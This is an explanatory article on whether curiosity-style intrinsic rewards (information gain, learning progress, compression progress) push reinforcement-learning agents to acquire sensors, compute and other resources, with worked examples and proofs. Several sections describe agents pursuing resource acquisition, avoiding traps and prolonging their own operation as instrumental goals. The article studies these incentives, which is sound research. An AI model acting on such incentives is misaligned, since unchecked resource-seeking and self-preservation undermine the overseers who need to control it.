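# Whether information-gain and learning-progress rewards favor acquiring compute and resources

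## What information-gain and learning-progress rewards pay for

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program or robot, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The reward usually comes from a task, such as scoring points in a game or reaching the exit of a maze. These rewards can be so rare that they give the agent almost no guidance, and since about 1990 researchers have experimented with intrinsic rewards, which an agent computes from its own learning or experience rather than from success at an outside task. Some intrinsic rewards are for learning itself. The agent receives them when its uncertainty about the world shrinks, when its predictions improve, or when it finds a shorter description of what it has seen.

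One argument is that an agent with such a reward has no reason, or no lasting reason, to acquire more sensors, machinery and computers, because the reward fades as the agent learns. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) proves that one family of these rewards goes to zero once the agent is certain enough about how its environment works. The opposing argument is that the fading reward sends the agent elsewhere. *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)* (Schmidhuber, 2010) gives the example of a dark room, which becomes boring as soon as the agent can predict it, so the agent has a motive to leave and to find or make new patterns. On this view, if the world outside is rich enough, there is always more to learn, and better sensors, longer arms and faster processors always raise the expected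 gain.

How far ahead the agent looks matters here as much as what it earns. In the standard formulation the agent seeks a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected value of

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t r_t ,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, the horizon $T$ is the last step that counts, and the discount factor $\gamma$ shrinks each reward a little more for every step of delay. Suppose that building a telescope takes 100 steps and then yields a reward of 100. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the agent values that prospect at about 37 today; with $\gamma = 0.9$ it values it at 0.003 and will never build the telescope. Schmidhuber dislikes discounting and adds up rewards over the agent's whole remaining life, which he notes gives the agent credit for actions that prolong that life.

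### Information gain

Take an agent that assigns a probability to every environment it considers possible and revises those probabilities by Bayes' rule after each observation. Write $p(\theta)$ for its belief in environment $\theta$ before an observation $o$ (the prior) and $p(\theta\mid o)$ for its belief afterwards (the posterior). Information gain is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior:

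$$\mathrm{IG}(o)=\sum_{\theta}p(\theta\mid o)\,\log_2\frac{p(\theta\mid o)}{p(\theta)} .$$

Information gain is zero if the observation leaves the agent's beliefs unchanged and positive otherwise. With base-2 logarithms, it is measured in bits, and *Model-Based Active Exploration* (2018) interprets it as the number of bits the agent has gathered about its environment.

The agent has to act before it sees $o$, so its choice depends on the expected gain. As *Adapting Behaviour via Intrinsic Reward* (2019) shows for a learner that updates exactly, this expectation equals the mutual information between the environment and the next observation:

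$$\mathbb{E}_o[\mathrm{IG}(o)]=I(\Theta;O)=H(\Theta)-H(\Theta\mid O).$$

$H(\Theta)$ is the prior entropy, the agent's initial uncertainty in bits, and $H(\Theta\mid O)$ is the uncertainty it expects to have left. (The idea of choosing experiments this way is much older than curious robots; *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (2020) credits it to Lindley's work of 1956.)

For example, an agent with a lever and a lamp may consider two environments equally likely, which gives a prior entropy of 1 bit. In one, the lever is reliable and lights the lamp on every pull, while in the other the lamp comes on at random, on half of the pulls. The agent therefore expects the lamp to light with 75% probability on the first pull. If it lights, the agent's belief that the lever is reliable rises from 1/2 to 2/3, a gain of 0.08 bits. If it stays dark, the agent knows that the lever is unreliable,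 a gain of 1 bit. The expected gain from the pull is $0.75\times 0.08+0.25\times 1\approx 0.31$ bits.

Before the pull, the agent has 0.81 bits of uncertainty about whether the lamp will light. Of this, 0.50 bits come from chance and can't be reduced, which researchers call aleatoric uncertainty. The other 0.31 bits are epistemic uncertainty, which the agent can reduce by learning which environment it is in. Once the lamp has failed to light once, every later pull has an expected information gain of zero, even though each outcome is now as hard to predict as a coin toss.

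Some works instead define the gain from a single observation as the fall in entropy. One is *AIXIjs* (2017), which describes a software demonstration of idealized agents. The two definitions agree on average, so the choice between them makes no difference to an agent that plans by expected values. On a single observation, however, they can differ even in sign. For example, an agent that is 90% sure of one environment and then sees evidence nine times more likely under the alternative ends up 50% sure of each. Its entropy has risen from 0.47 bits to 1 bit, so its gain is −0.53 bits under the entropy definition, while the divergence is +0.74 bits.

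*AIXIjs* also covers knowledge-seeking agents, idealized Bayesian agents whose only goal is to gain information about their environment. Real systems approximate the information gain. *VIME* (2016), for example, adds a multiple of it to the task reward. The exact posterior is generally impossible to compute, so VIME uses a neural network that keeps approximate probability distributions over its own parameters. The 2022 survey *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* concludes that information gain remains hard to estimate efficiently and to use in difficult tasks.

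An idealized agent that does exact Bayesian inference immediately draws every conclusion its data imply, so it gets reward from new observations but never from using more compute to analyze the ones it already has.

### Learning progress

Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, wanted a reward that would run on a physical robot, which they placed on a baby's play mat among objects it could learn to handle. Their robot keeps a list of its squared prediction errors and compares two averages, one of its recent errors and one from a little earlier:

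$$\text{learning progress}(t)=\bar e(t-\tau)-\bar e(t).$$

Here $\bar e$ is the error averaged over a run of trials. The gap $\tau$ between the two averages is typically 15 trials, and the smoothing parameter that sets the length of each average is typically 25. If the average error on a task falls from 0.40 to 0.25, the reward is 0.15. The reward is 0 for pure noise, where the error stays at 0.50, and for a mastered task, where it stays at 0.01. If the error rises, the reward is negative. If the improving task levels off at 0.25, its reward also drops to 0 after about 40 more trials, because both averages then include only errors of 0.25.

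Comparing earlier and later prediction errors measures learning only within one kind of activity. If errors were compared across activities, a robot that switched from watching noise (error 0.50) to a mastered task (error 0.01) would receive a reward of 0.49 without learning anything. Oudeyer and colleagues therefore have the robot divide its experience into regions, each with its own predictor and list of errors, and split a region in two when it contains too many examples.

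They also simplify the planning by having their robot maximize only the reward it expects at the next step. This keeps the experiments easy to interpret but rules out giving up reward now to get more later. Schmidhuber complains that such a robot prefers a small immediate reward to many huge later ones. His complaint is decisive for the question of resources, because this robot could not build the telescope however much it would learn from it.

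The choice of error measure also affects when the reward fades. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) rewards the agent for the fall in the logarithm of its predictor's error from one update to the next, using a separate network to estimate the error before the update. A fall from 0.40 to 0.25 gives a reward of 0.47, and so does a fall from 0.0040 to 0.0025. The window method would give 0.15 for the first and 0.0015 for the second. An agent rewarded on the logarithmic scale can keep getting rewards for smaller and smaller corrections in a task that the robot on the play mat would have dropped long before.

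Hou and colleagues prove that, under Gaussian noise, their reward is never smaller than a fixed multiple of the information gain. With a further technical condition, they also prove that the reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero. These results are enough to keep the agent away from things it cannot learn. They are somewhat weaker than the paper's description of the reward as a monotone indicator of information gain, because they don't guarantee that more information always means more reward.

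### Compression progress

Schmidhuber's version, which he worked out in papers from 2006 to 2010, replaces beliefs and errors with the length of a description. The agent stores its whole history of actions and observations and keeps a compressor, a program from which it can reconstruct that history. The cost $C$ is the number of bits needed for the predictor itself plus the bits needed to record where its predictions went wrong. In Schmidhuber (2008), *Driven by Compression Progress*, the reward is the number of bits that an improved compressor saves:

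$$r_{\text{int}}(t+1)=C\big(p_{\text{old}},h\big)-C\big(p_{\text{new}},h\big).$$

Both compressors have to work on the same history $h$. Otherwise the agent would pay a penalty merely because its history had grown.

Suppose the history is 1,000 yes-or-no sensor readings that look random and take 1,000 bits to record. The agent discovers a rule that takes 120 bits to write down and predicts 95% of the readings. Recording the exceptions takes about 286 bits, so the new total is 406 bits and the reward is 594. A refinement then raises accuracy to 96% but adds 80 bits to the rule. The exceptions shrink to 242 bits, but the total rises by 36 bits to 442. With a history of 10,000 readings, the same refinement would have lowered the total by 361 bits, so a longer record makes finer models worth having.

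Compression progress does not require new observations. Schmidhuber says an agent can either improve its compression of data it has already stored or generate more data and learn to compress that. A physicist who finds a law in old measurements is doing the first.

### The noisy television

All three rewards were developed partly in response to a problem with simpler novelty rewards, which send the agent to whatever it finds unfamiliar or predicts badly. Some novelty rewards use the agent's prediction error, and others use counts of how often it has met a situation before, with rarer situations earning more. Schmidhuber used prediction error in 1990, on the optimistic assumption that a predictor with large errors would go on to improve. By 1991 he was rewarding the improvement instead.

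The standard illustration is a television showing static. Hou and colleagues write the agent's next observation as $g(s',a)+\epsilon$, a part that follows from the state of the world and the agent's action, plus noise that is independent of both. Static is nearly all $\epsilon$. Every frame is new and no frame helps to predict the next, so an agent with a novelty reward can settle in front of the screen for good. In a worse variant it holds the remote control and can summon the noise whenever it likes. With the error figures used above:

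| Situation | Reward for prediction error | Reward for learning progress |
|---|---|---|
| Static, error steady at 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Learnable task, error down from 0.40 to 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Mastered task, error steady at 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |

The error-driven agent keeps picking the static, because the learnable task yields less reward as the agent gets better at it. The agent rewarded for learning progress picks the learnable task. So does an agent rewarded for information gain, once it knows that the screen shows static (finding that out earns some reward, as with the unreliable lever). An agent rewarded for compression progress also picks the learnable task, because noise has no shorter description. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) draws a similar contrast between idealized agents, where one seeks entropy and so gets distracted by noise,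 while the other seeks information gain and tries to tell environments apart.

In practice, Hou and colleagues point out, most methods for separating noise from learnable structure need either strong assumptions or a lot of data, so noise can dominate early exploration even when the agent's reward is well chosen. What counts as noise also depends on the learner. Oudeyer and colleagues describe a robot that runs fast into a wall because it cannot predict how it will bounce. The bounce obeys ordinary mechanics, but predicting it would take precise knowledge of the robot's body and the wall. The bounce is therefore noise to this robot, though a robot with better sensors and a better model could learn to predict it.

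### Where the three rewards come apart

*Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) treats information gain, learning progress and compression progress as closely related, since each measures a change in the learner's uncertainty or in the length of its description. None of the three includes the others as special cases. Information gain and learning progress usually don't count the size of the model, and learning progress can use any error measure the designer chooses. For example, the 96% rule above lowers the error rate from 0.05 to 0.04, so learning progress rewards it, but on a short history compression progress gives it a penalty of 36 bits.

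The digits of π show a sharper difference between the two rewards. Schmidhuber observes that the digits look random to any simple statistical learner, although a very short program generates them all. An agent that has only statistical hypotheses, and has concluded that the digits are random, expects no further information from them. An agent that can search through programs could compress the whole sequence into a few lines, and with enough computing time it might find the program without looking at any new digits.

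Herrmann and Schmidhuber also point out that all three rewards measure progress after the agent has made the effort, whereas an agent deciding where to go next needs an estimate beforehand. They propose estimating future progress from how the description has shortened with computing time so far. Any decision to acquire a telescope would therefore depend on a forecast, and a learning agent can be badly wrong about what it has not yet seen.

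### Sensors, reach and compute

Different kinds of resources enter these formulas at different places. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues, 2018) describes agent and world as a loop, with separate variables for the environment's state, the sensor values it produces, the agent's memory and the agent's actions. These variables are a convenient way to sort the resources.

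Sensors determine what the agent can observe. A blind agent gains no information however many times it pulls the lever, because its observation is the same whether or not the lamp lights. With a light sensor, its next pull is worth 0.31 bits.

Reach determines what the agent can act on. A longer arm lets it pull a second lever but doesn't change what it can see. A curious agent gains from the new lever only if it can observe the lever's effects and doesn't already know them.

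Compute means processing and memory. In the loop, memory has its own variable, and processing turns memory into predictions and choices. The definitions differ most on compute. Extra compute adds nothing for an exact Bayesian, but it can help a bounded learner, one with limited processing and memory, find structure in what looked like noise, and compression progress can reward that directly.

Information-gain and learning-progress rewards differ from empowerment, an intrinsic reward that measures how much an agent's actions can influence what it later observes. Caron and colleagues write empowerment as the mutual information between action and next state. Gaining more influence raises empowerment more or less by definition, even in a world the agent already understands completely, and Schmidhuber notes that empowerment's inventors assume the agent already has a good model of the world. Learning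 rewards have no such direct link to power. If they favor acquiring resources, it is because of what the agent expects to learn with them.

### Learning as a goal and information as a means

Almost any capable agent gathers information, whatever its reward, because goals such as winning at chess or making titanium cubes require finding things out. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an essay on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that such an agent doesn't need curiosity to do this. It can estimate how much knowing more would improve its decisions, and investigate when the improvement is worth the effort. They compare a drive to learn for its own sake to a drug that makes people love opening car doors. People open car doors to get to the shops, and enjoying it would not help them shop.

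Suppose each lighting of the lamp is worth 1 to an agent, and a second device reliably yields 0.8 per turn. The untested lever is worth 0.75 on average, so an uninformed agent takes the device. If the agent could learn whether the lever is reliable, it would switch to the lever in the half of cases where it is, and average 0.9. That knowledge is therefore worth 0.1 per turn, or 10 over a hundred turns. If the device yielded 1.2 instead, the knowledge would be worth nothing, because no finding would change the agent's decision. An information-gain reward has the same expected value for the first pull, 0.31 bits, in both cases.

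Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to rely on the calculation, and think that one which started out curious might well replace the drive with something more efficient. They consider this the most likely outcome, though not a certain one. Their argument is about which minds would adopt curiosity, so it leaves open what a mind would do if its designers had built the reward in. But it shows how easily the two motives can be mistaken for each other. One of their imagined agents wants only tasty cheesecake. It uses up a galaxy over a million years trying out recipes, then stops exploring and makes the best one forever. During those million years, its behavior would be hard to distinguish from insatiable curiosity, even though it seeks resources only because it wants cheesecake.

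Working systems commonly add the two kinds of reward together, as $r_t=r^{e}_t+\beta r^{i}_t$, where $r^{e}$ is the task reward, $r^{i}$ is the intrinsic reward and $\beta$ is a weight. Caron and colleagues want the intrinsic part to fade, because a permanent bonus could pull the agent away from the best way of doing its task. If such an agent starts collecting sensors or processors, the task may be the reason. Schmidhuber's formal treatment of curiosity sets the external reward to zero, so any tendency to acquire resources in that case has to come from the reward for learning.

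## The argument that curiosity rewards run out

The case for a self-limiting drive has four steps:

1. An agent rewarded for learning earns reward only when its uncertainty falls.
2. It starts with a finite amount of uncertainty.
3. Its reward therefore tends to zero as it learns.
4. Sensors, reach and compute are worth having only for the learning they make possible, so the agent's motive to acquire them fades as well.

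A short proof shows that the information-gain reward tends to zero under a few conditions, but the proof alone does not establish the conclusion about resources.

### The entropy bound

Write $h_t$ for the agent's history after $t$ steps and $U_t$ for the uncertainty it has left, meaning the entropy of its beliefs given that history. At the start, $U_0=H(\Theta)$, the prior entropy. The expected gain from the next observation equals the expected fall in uncertainty:

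$$g_t=U_{t-1}-\mathbb{E}[U_t\mid h_{t-1}].$$

Averaging over histories and adding up the first $n$ steps gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}[g_t]=\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big(\mathbb{E}[U_{t-1}]-\mathbb{E}[U_t]\big)=H(\Theta)-\mathbb{E}[U_n]\le H(\Theta).$$

The intermediate terms in the sum cancel, leaving only the first and last, and the last can't be negative. The bound doesn't depend on the agent's policy, so a better explorer collects its bits sooner but still can't expect more than $H(\Theta)$ in total. For the agent with the lever and the lamp, which starts with 1 bit of uncertainty, the expected gains from the first five pulls are 0.31, 0.24, 0.17, 0.11 and 0.07 bits. The expected total after ten pulls is 0.994 bits.

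An agent that considers 1,024 environments equally likely has a prior entropy of $\log_2 1024=10$ bits, and its total expected information gain cannot exceed that. Let $N$ be the number of steps on which its expected gain is at least 0.01 bits. Those steps contribute at least $0.01\,\mathbb{E}[N]$ bits in expectation, so $\mathbb{E}[N]\le 1{,}000$, however long the agent runs.

An agent can come within a factor of two of that ceiling. Suppose the 1,024 environments differ only in the combination that opens a lock, and the agent can try one combination at a time. The first try has an expected gain of 0.011 bits, and the agent needs about 512 tries on average to learn the combination. An unlucky agent needs 1,023, which is more than 1,000 but consistent with the ceiling, because the ceiling applies to the average. The expected gain rises after each failure because fewer combinations remain,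 and it reaches one bit when two are left.

The bound limits an average over the environments the agent considers possible, weighted by its prior, so a single run can exceed it. The agent from the previous section that was 90% sure of one environment had only 0.47 bits of uncertainty but gained 0.74 bits from one observation that pointed the other way. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) gets a guarantee for the environment the agent is actually in by dividing the bound by that environment's prior probability. With 1,024 equally likely candidates, this raises the ceiling from 1,000 steps to 1,024,000. This ceiling is crude but finite, which is enough to show that the expected gain tends to zero with probability 1.

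The guarantee fails if the agent's prior excludes the true environment. Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent considers only two hypotheses, equally likely at first: the coin lands heads 60% of the time, or tails 60% of the time. The agent starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. Heads and tails are equally common and cancel each other as evidence, so its beliefs return to 50/50 about 800 times in a million tosses. Each time, it expects to gain 0.029 bits from the next toss. Those expected gains alone add up to about 23 bits, and the total grows without limit as the tosses continue.

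Learning-progress rewards also telescope within one kind of activity, so their total depends on how far the error falls, not on how long the fall takes. With the 15-trial gap that Oudeyer and colleagues used, a fall in error from 0.40 to 0.25 yields a total reward of 15 × 0.15 = 2.25, and a fall from 0.40 to zero would yield 6. The logarithmic reward of Hou and colleagues has no such limit. Each halving of the error yields 0.69, so the total would keep growing for as long as a predictor could keep halving its error. The reward ends only if the error reaches a floor, such as one set by unpredictable noise.

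### Agents that seek only knowledge

Knowledge-seeking agents are the clearest case for the argument, because they have no outside task. Orseau proposed one in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), describing it as halfway between two older ideals, Solomonoff induction and AIXI. Solomonoff induction predicts data by weighing every program that could have produced them, giving shorter programs more weight. AIXI uses predictions of this kind to choose the actions with the highest expected external reward. Orseau's agent also uses these predictions but has no external reward, so it needs no teacher, and its goal is to explore its world entirely. Biehl and colleagues trace knowledge seeking further back, to work by Storck and others in 1995.

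Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes two versions. The entropy-seeking agent maximizes its expected surprise, $-\log_2\xi(o)$, where $\xi(o)$ is the probability it gives to the observation after averaging over all the environments it considers possible. That expectation is the entropy of the next observation, which has two parts:

$$H(O)=I(\Theta;O)+H(O\mid\Theta).$$

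Here $I(\Theta;O)$ is the expected information gain and $H(O\mid\Theta)$ is the aleatoric uncertainty, the part of the entropy due to chance. In a deterministic environment that term is zero, so seeking entropy is the same as seeking information.

The entropy-seeker therefore receives 0.81 bits of reward for the first pull of the lever instead of 0.31, and once the lamp has failed to light, it receives 1 bit for every further pull instead of nothing. It prefers watching a hundred coins to watching one, and the prior entropy does not limit its total reward. The self-limiting argument does not apply to this agent, because it is rewarded for unpredictability whether or not its uncertainty about the environment falls.

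Leike also describes how the entropy-seeker can go wrong without noise. Some programs stop producing output, so the agent's probabilities for its next observation can add up to less than 1. In his example, one action would tell two candidate environments apart but has only a 10% chance of producing an observation. The other action has a 50% chance, but the observation is the same in both environments. The entropy formula gives the informative action a score of 0.43 and the useless one 0.5. If the agent first rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, the scores become 1 bit and 0 bits, and it chooses the informative action.

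In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) reward an agent only for information gain, so it gets no reward from noise. They show that the agent learns to predict the consequences of actions it never takes, which an agent that only pursues external reward may never do.

They also found that the information-seeking agent avoids actions that lead into inescapable traps, which counts against a simple reading of the self-limiting argument. An agent with 7 bits left to learn would lose the chance to learn them if it fell into a pit where every observation is the same. Staying out of the pit is therefore an instrumental goal, one the agent pursues because it helps achieve another. A finite total of information doesn't prevent such goals from arising, although less is at stake when fewer bits are left.

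### How BayesExp and Inq let exploration die out

Fading curiosity is useful for an agent that has a task other than exploring. AIXI can explore too little and settle permanently on a poor policy, while an agent that explores at a constant rate never stops losing reward to exploration. The entropy bound can help an agent avoid both problems by exploring while there is information to gain and then turning to its task.

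*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Exploration* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2014) combines the Bayes-optimal policy with an exploring policy. Leike gives a version of the resulting agent, BayesExp. It uses a threshold $\varepsilon_t$ that slowly falls to zero and an effective horizon $L_t$, the number of steps after which only a fraction $\varepsilon_t$ of the discount weight remains. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a threshold of 0.01, the horizon is 459 steps. At each decision, the agent calculates the most information it could expect to gain within this horizon. If that amount exceeds the threshold, it behaves as a knowledge-seeking agent for the next $L_t$ steps. Otherwise it takes one step toward its task and checks again.

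With a finite prior entropy, it is easy to count how much exploring this allows. Every exploration phase that began by step $t$ had an expected gain above $\varepsilon_t$, so the agent can expect at most $H(\Theta)/\varepsilon_t$ of them. Each lasts at most $L_t$ steps, which limits the expected share of time spent exploring to

$$\frac{H(\Theta)\,L_t}{t\,\varepsilon_t}.$$

*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* requires $L_t/(t\varepsilon_t)$ to go to zero because, by the formula, the share then goes to zero too. This can take a long time. With 10 bits of prior entropy, $\gamma=0.99$ and a threshold of $1/\sqrt t$, the formula gives no useful limit for the first million steps. It caps the share at 11% over the first ten billion steps and 1.4% over the first trillion. An agent with only 1,024 candidates would normally finish far sooner, but the bound alone doesn't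 guarantee that.

Inq, the Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner that Cohen and colleagues introduced, mixes exploration into its task at random. It considers "expeditions" of every length $m$, each planned to gain as much information as possible. It takes the next step of an expedition with probability

$$\min\left\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\ \eta\,V\right\},$$

where $V$ is the expected information gain of the whole expedition and $\eta$ is a constant. The fraction keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than 1 and makes long expeditions rare, with a maximum of 1/2 for a one-step expedition and 1/1,100 for a ten-step one. The other term makes exploration proportional to what the agent expects to learn. Inq never commits itself to an expedition in advance. To complete one of ten steps, it has to choose at random to continue on ten separate occasions.

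Cohen and colleagues use the same telescoping sum as above to prove that Inq's total probability of exploring goes to zero. They also prove that its performance approaches the best possible in any computable environment, provided Inq does not become ever more farsighted. The same reasoning appears in work on other learning algorithms. In *Information-Theoretic Confidence Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, Lu and Van Roy (2019) relate an agent's performance in each period to its information gain. Their limit on the total reward the agent loses while learning depends on its initial uncertainty.

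An agent can keep exploring forever even as its probability of exploring falls to zero. If it explores with probability $1/t$ at step $t$, it can expect to explore about 14 times in its first million steps, another 14 times by the trillionth, and so on forever. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, consider an agent whose performance is certain to approach the optimum in every computable environment, and which can't get near-maximal reward forever in the one it is in. They show that from any recognizable situation that keeps recurring, such an agent carries out every computable plan infinitely often. If some of those plans can destroy it, it eventually either destroys itself or loses the ability to do so. It will also try plans to acquire resources, however rarely.

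AIXI, which has no added curiosity, can stop exploring altogether. In an example from the same paper, one action always yields a reward of 0.5. The other yields 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or it yields 0 forever. Trying the uncertain action once at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. After a failure at step 100, another try would lower it to 0.455 at most, so the agent never tries again. It still has something to learn, but the expected benefit is smaller than the reward it would give up. A pure knowledge-seeking agent has no sure reward of 0.5 to give up, so whether a small remaining information gain still motivates an agent depends on its alternatives.

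### Finite uncertainty is a property of the prior

The proof works only if the prior has finite entropy, and the universal prior, the most famous one in this field, does not. It gives an environment a weight of $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Longer programs get less weight, but there are so many of them that the entropy is infinite.

A simplified version shows how this can happen. It groups the environments by the length $k$ of their shortest program and gives each group a share of the prior proportional to $1/k^2$. These shares have a finite sum, so they can form a probability distribution. An environment in group $k$ has probability $2^{-k}$, so learning that it is the true one provides $k$ bits of information. The entropy is the sum of each group's share times $k$, which is proportional to $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots$ and grows without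 limit. The real universal prior puts even more weight on long programs.

Cohen and colleagues avoid the problem in their work on Inq by using $2^{-K(1+\varepsilon)}$ instead, with any $\varepsilon$ above zero. In the simplified version, this reduces the entropy from infinity to about 3.1 bits when $\varepsilon=0.01$ and about 5.8 bits when $\varepsilon=0.0001$. The world and the agent's sensors are the same in all these cases, so how much there is to learn, in the sense the proof needs, depends on how the designer spread the agent's initial beliefs.

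If the entropy is infinite, the proof no longer applies, but the rewards may still run out. For example, an expected gain of $1/t$ bits at step $t$ would fall to zero even though the total grew forever.

Leike notes that for an agent with an infinite horizon, the expected total information gain may not converge, and that either discounting or a finite-entropy prior fixes this. The self-limiting argument needs the finite-entropy prior, because discounting makes the agent's goal well defined but gives no reason to expect saturation, the fall of the reward toward zero. With $\gamma=0.99$, an agent that gained 1 bit on every step forever would have a discounted total of 100 bits, even though its reward never fell.

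A finite amount of information can also be very large. An agent that is uncertain about a billion independent yes-or-no facts has a billion bits to learn. The bound then allows up to 100 billion steps with an expected gain of 0.01 bits or more. At one step per second, that many steps would take over 3,000 years.

### Local and global saturation

The bound concerns the agent's uncertainty about its whole environment. An agent can run out of things to learn from what it can reach now (local saturation) long before it has learned everything it could about the whole environment (global saturation).

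Suppose the 1,024 environments combine 8 possible arrangements of a room with 128 possible arrangements of the world outside. The room accounts for 3 of the 10 bits and the outside for 7. Once the agent knows the room, it can expect no more information from studying it, so all of its future reward must come from outside. If the door is locked, a key is worth up to 7 bits. Before local saturation, the agent could earn reward by studying the room instead of making a key, but afterwards it no longer has that alternative.

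This is Schmidhuber's dark room example in terms of entropy. The agent leaves because the reward fades. Cohen and colleagues saw a mild form of this when they ran BayesExp and Inq in simulated grids, where both agents always had an incentive to explore the frontier of unvisited cells. If an agent needs a tool to get past the frontier, it also has an incentive to get the tool.

An agent responds this way only if it plans far enough ahead to anticipate the reward that follows the work of making the key, which the robot on the play mat could not do. It must also be uncertain about what is outside. If an agent is sure, rightly or wrongly, that nothing exists outside the room, its prior entropy is 3 bits and a key would not increase the information it expects to gain.

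A defender of the self-limiting argument can reply that this motive for expansion lasts only while the agent could still reach something learnable. Once the agent has learned the outside too, a second key would bring no further reward. The entropy bound also limits the number of expansions. An agent with 10 bits of prior entropy can expect to undertake at most 1,000 separate projects that each have an expected gain of at least 0.01 bits. Facts that no possible instrument could reveal don't give the agent a reason to expand either, because no observation could reduce its uncertainty about them, however large that uncertainty is.

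This reply is sound if the agent's prior has finite entropy and includes the true environment. But the bound limits only how many bits the agent can expect to gain, not the resources it uses to get each one. The lock takes a few hundred tries, but in another environment the last bit might require a measurement with a telescope the size of a city, and the same proof would apply.

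## Whether a rich world can be exhausted

Schmidhuber's side of the dispute assumes a world so rich that the agent always has more to learn. This could mean that the total amount to learn has no limit, or that the agent keeps learning a worthwhile amount from each new observation. For a large class of signals, the total has no limit, but the agent eventually learns too little from each new observation for it to be worthwhile.

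### Three ways the total can grow

*Predictability, complexity and learning* (Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby, 2001) examines how much an observer can learn about a signal's future from its past. This quantity, called predictive information, is the mutual information between past and future, in bits. If the signal follows a rule with unknown parameters, the information that past observations carry about an unlimited future equals the information they carry about those parameters. It is therefore the sum of the expected information gains from all the observations so far, which is the total reward an information-gain agent can expect from making them.

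The total information an observer can gain can stay finite. In a purely periodic signal, for example, an observer who knows the pattern only needs to find the signal's current position in the cycle. If the cycle has 1,024 steps, this takes 10 bits, and further watching adds no information.

If the rule has $K$ unknown numerical parameters, the total grows without limit, but only logarithmically:

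$$I(N)\approx\frac{K}{2}\log_2 N ,$$

where $N$ is the number of observations. A coin with an unknown bias has one such parameter. The typical error in an estimate of the bias shrinks with the square root of the number of tosses, so four times as many tosses halve the error, which is worth one more bit of precision. With ten parameters, every fourfold increase in the data brings 10 bits. Going from 1,000 observations to 1,000,000 is almost exactly five fourfold increases and adds about 50 bits.

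Growth as a power of $N$, with an exponent between 0 and 1, is the fastest of the three. It occurs when more data let the learner make out more detail, so the number of parameters worth estimating keeps rising. An agent might estimate an unknown distribution with a histogram and narrow the bins as it collects readings. If the number of bins grows as the square root of $N$, the agent has about 32 bins after 1,000 readings and 1,000 after a million, and its total information also rises about 32-fold.

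The gain from a single observation is the slope of the total, which for $K$ parameters is $K/(2N\ln 2)$. Using the same slope for the histogram, with $K=\sqrt N$, and leaving out constants that depend on the prior, gives these approximate figures:

| | Cycle of 1,024 steps | Ten parameters | Growing histogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total after 1,000 observations | 10 bits | 50 bits | 46 bits |
| Total after 1,000,000 | 10 bits | 100 bits | 1,440 bits |
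| Total after 1,000,000,000 | 10 bits | 150 bits | 45,600 bits |
| Gain from the millionth | 0 | 0.000007 bits | 0.0007 bits |

Bialek and colleagues found all three patterns in simulated chains of a billion tiny magnets, each pointing up or down and influenced by others. In the first chain, the strength of the influence was fixed, and an observer needed to know only the last magnet to predict the next. In the second, the strength of the influence between neighbors changed every 400,000 magnets, so observing more magnets gave a better estimate of the current strength, and the total grew logarithmically. In the third, distant magnets also influenced each other. Observing more magnets revealed ever weaker and more distant influences, and the total followed a power law.

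Real data may well resemble the third chain. *Complexity Through Nonextensivity* cites evidence of power-law growth from Shannon's experiment on how well people predict English text and from later analyses of large text collections. If so, an agent reading through a library would have much more to learn than one measuring ten constants.

Even so, the gain per observation tends to zero in every case. Bialek and colleagues call this a law of diminishing returns and show that it holds for any signal whose statistics stay the same over time, because the predictive part of the data must grow more slowly than the data. If each observation of the ten-parameter signal also contains one bit of noise, a million observations amount to about a million bits, of which 100 help with prediction.

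### Which quantity matters to the agent

Both sides of the dispute are right, because an agent can always learn more even as it gains less from each observation. Whether the total left to learn or the gain per observation drives its behavior depends on how far ahead it looks.

After a million observations, an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 values everything it could still learn about the ten parameters at about 0.0007 bits, and everything it could still learn about the histogram at about 0.07 bits. An agent that doesn't discount and expects to make another 999 million observations can expect to gain 50 bits from the ten parameters and about 44,000 from the histogram. The agent learning the histogram has good reason to protect its sensor and survive for as long as it can.

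The growth law also affects how much an agent gains from a faster instrument. Doubling the observations the agent makes by a given date adds 5 bits to the ten-parameter total, whether it would otherwise have made a thousand observations or a billion. The same doubling multiplies the histogram's total by 1.41, which adds about 600 bits for an agent that would otherwise have made a million observations.

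Learning-progress rewards shrink faster than information-gain rewards. For a ten-parameter signal with Gaussian noise, the squared error is about 1% above its floor after 1,000 observations and 0.1% above it after 10,000. If the agent compares errors 15 observations apart, as the robot on the play mat did, its learning-progress reward falls a hundredfold from the 1,000th observation to the 10,000th, while the expected information gain falls tenfold.

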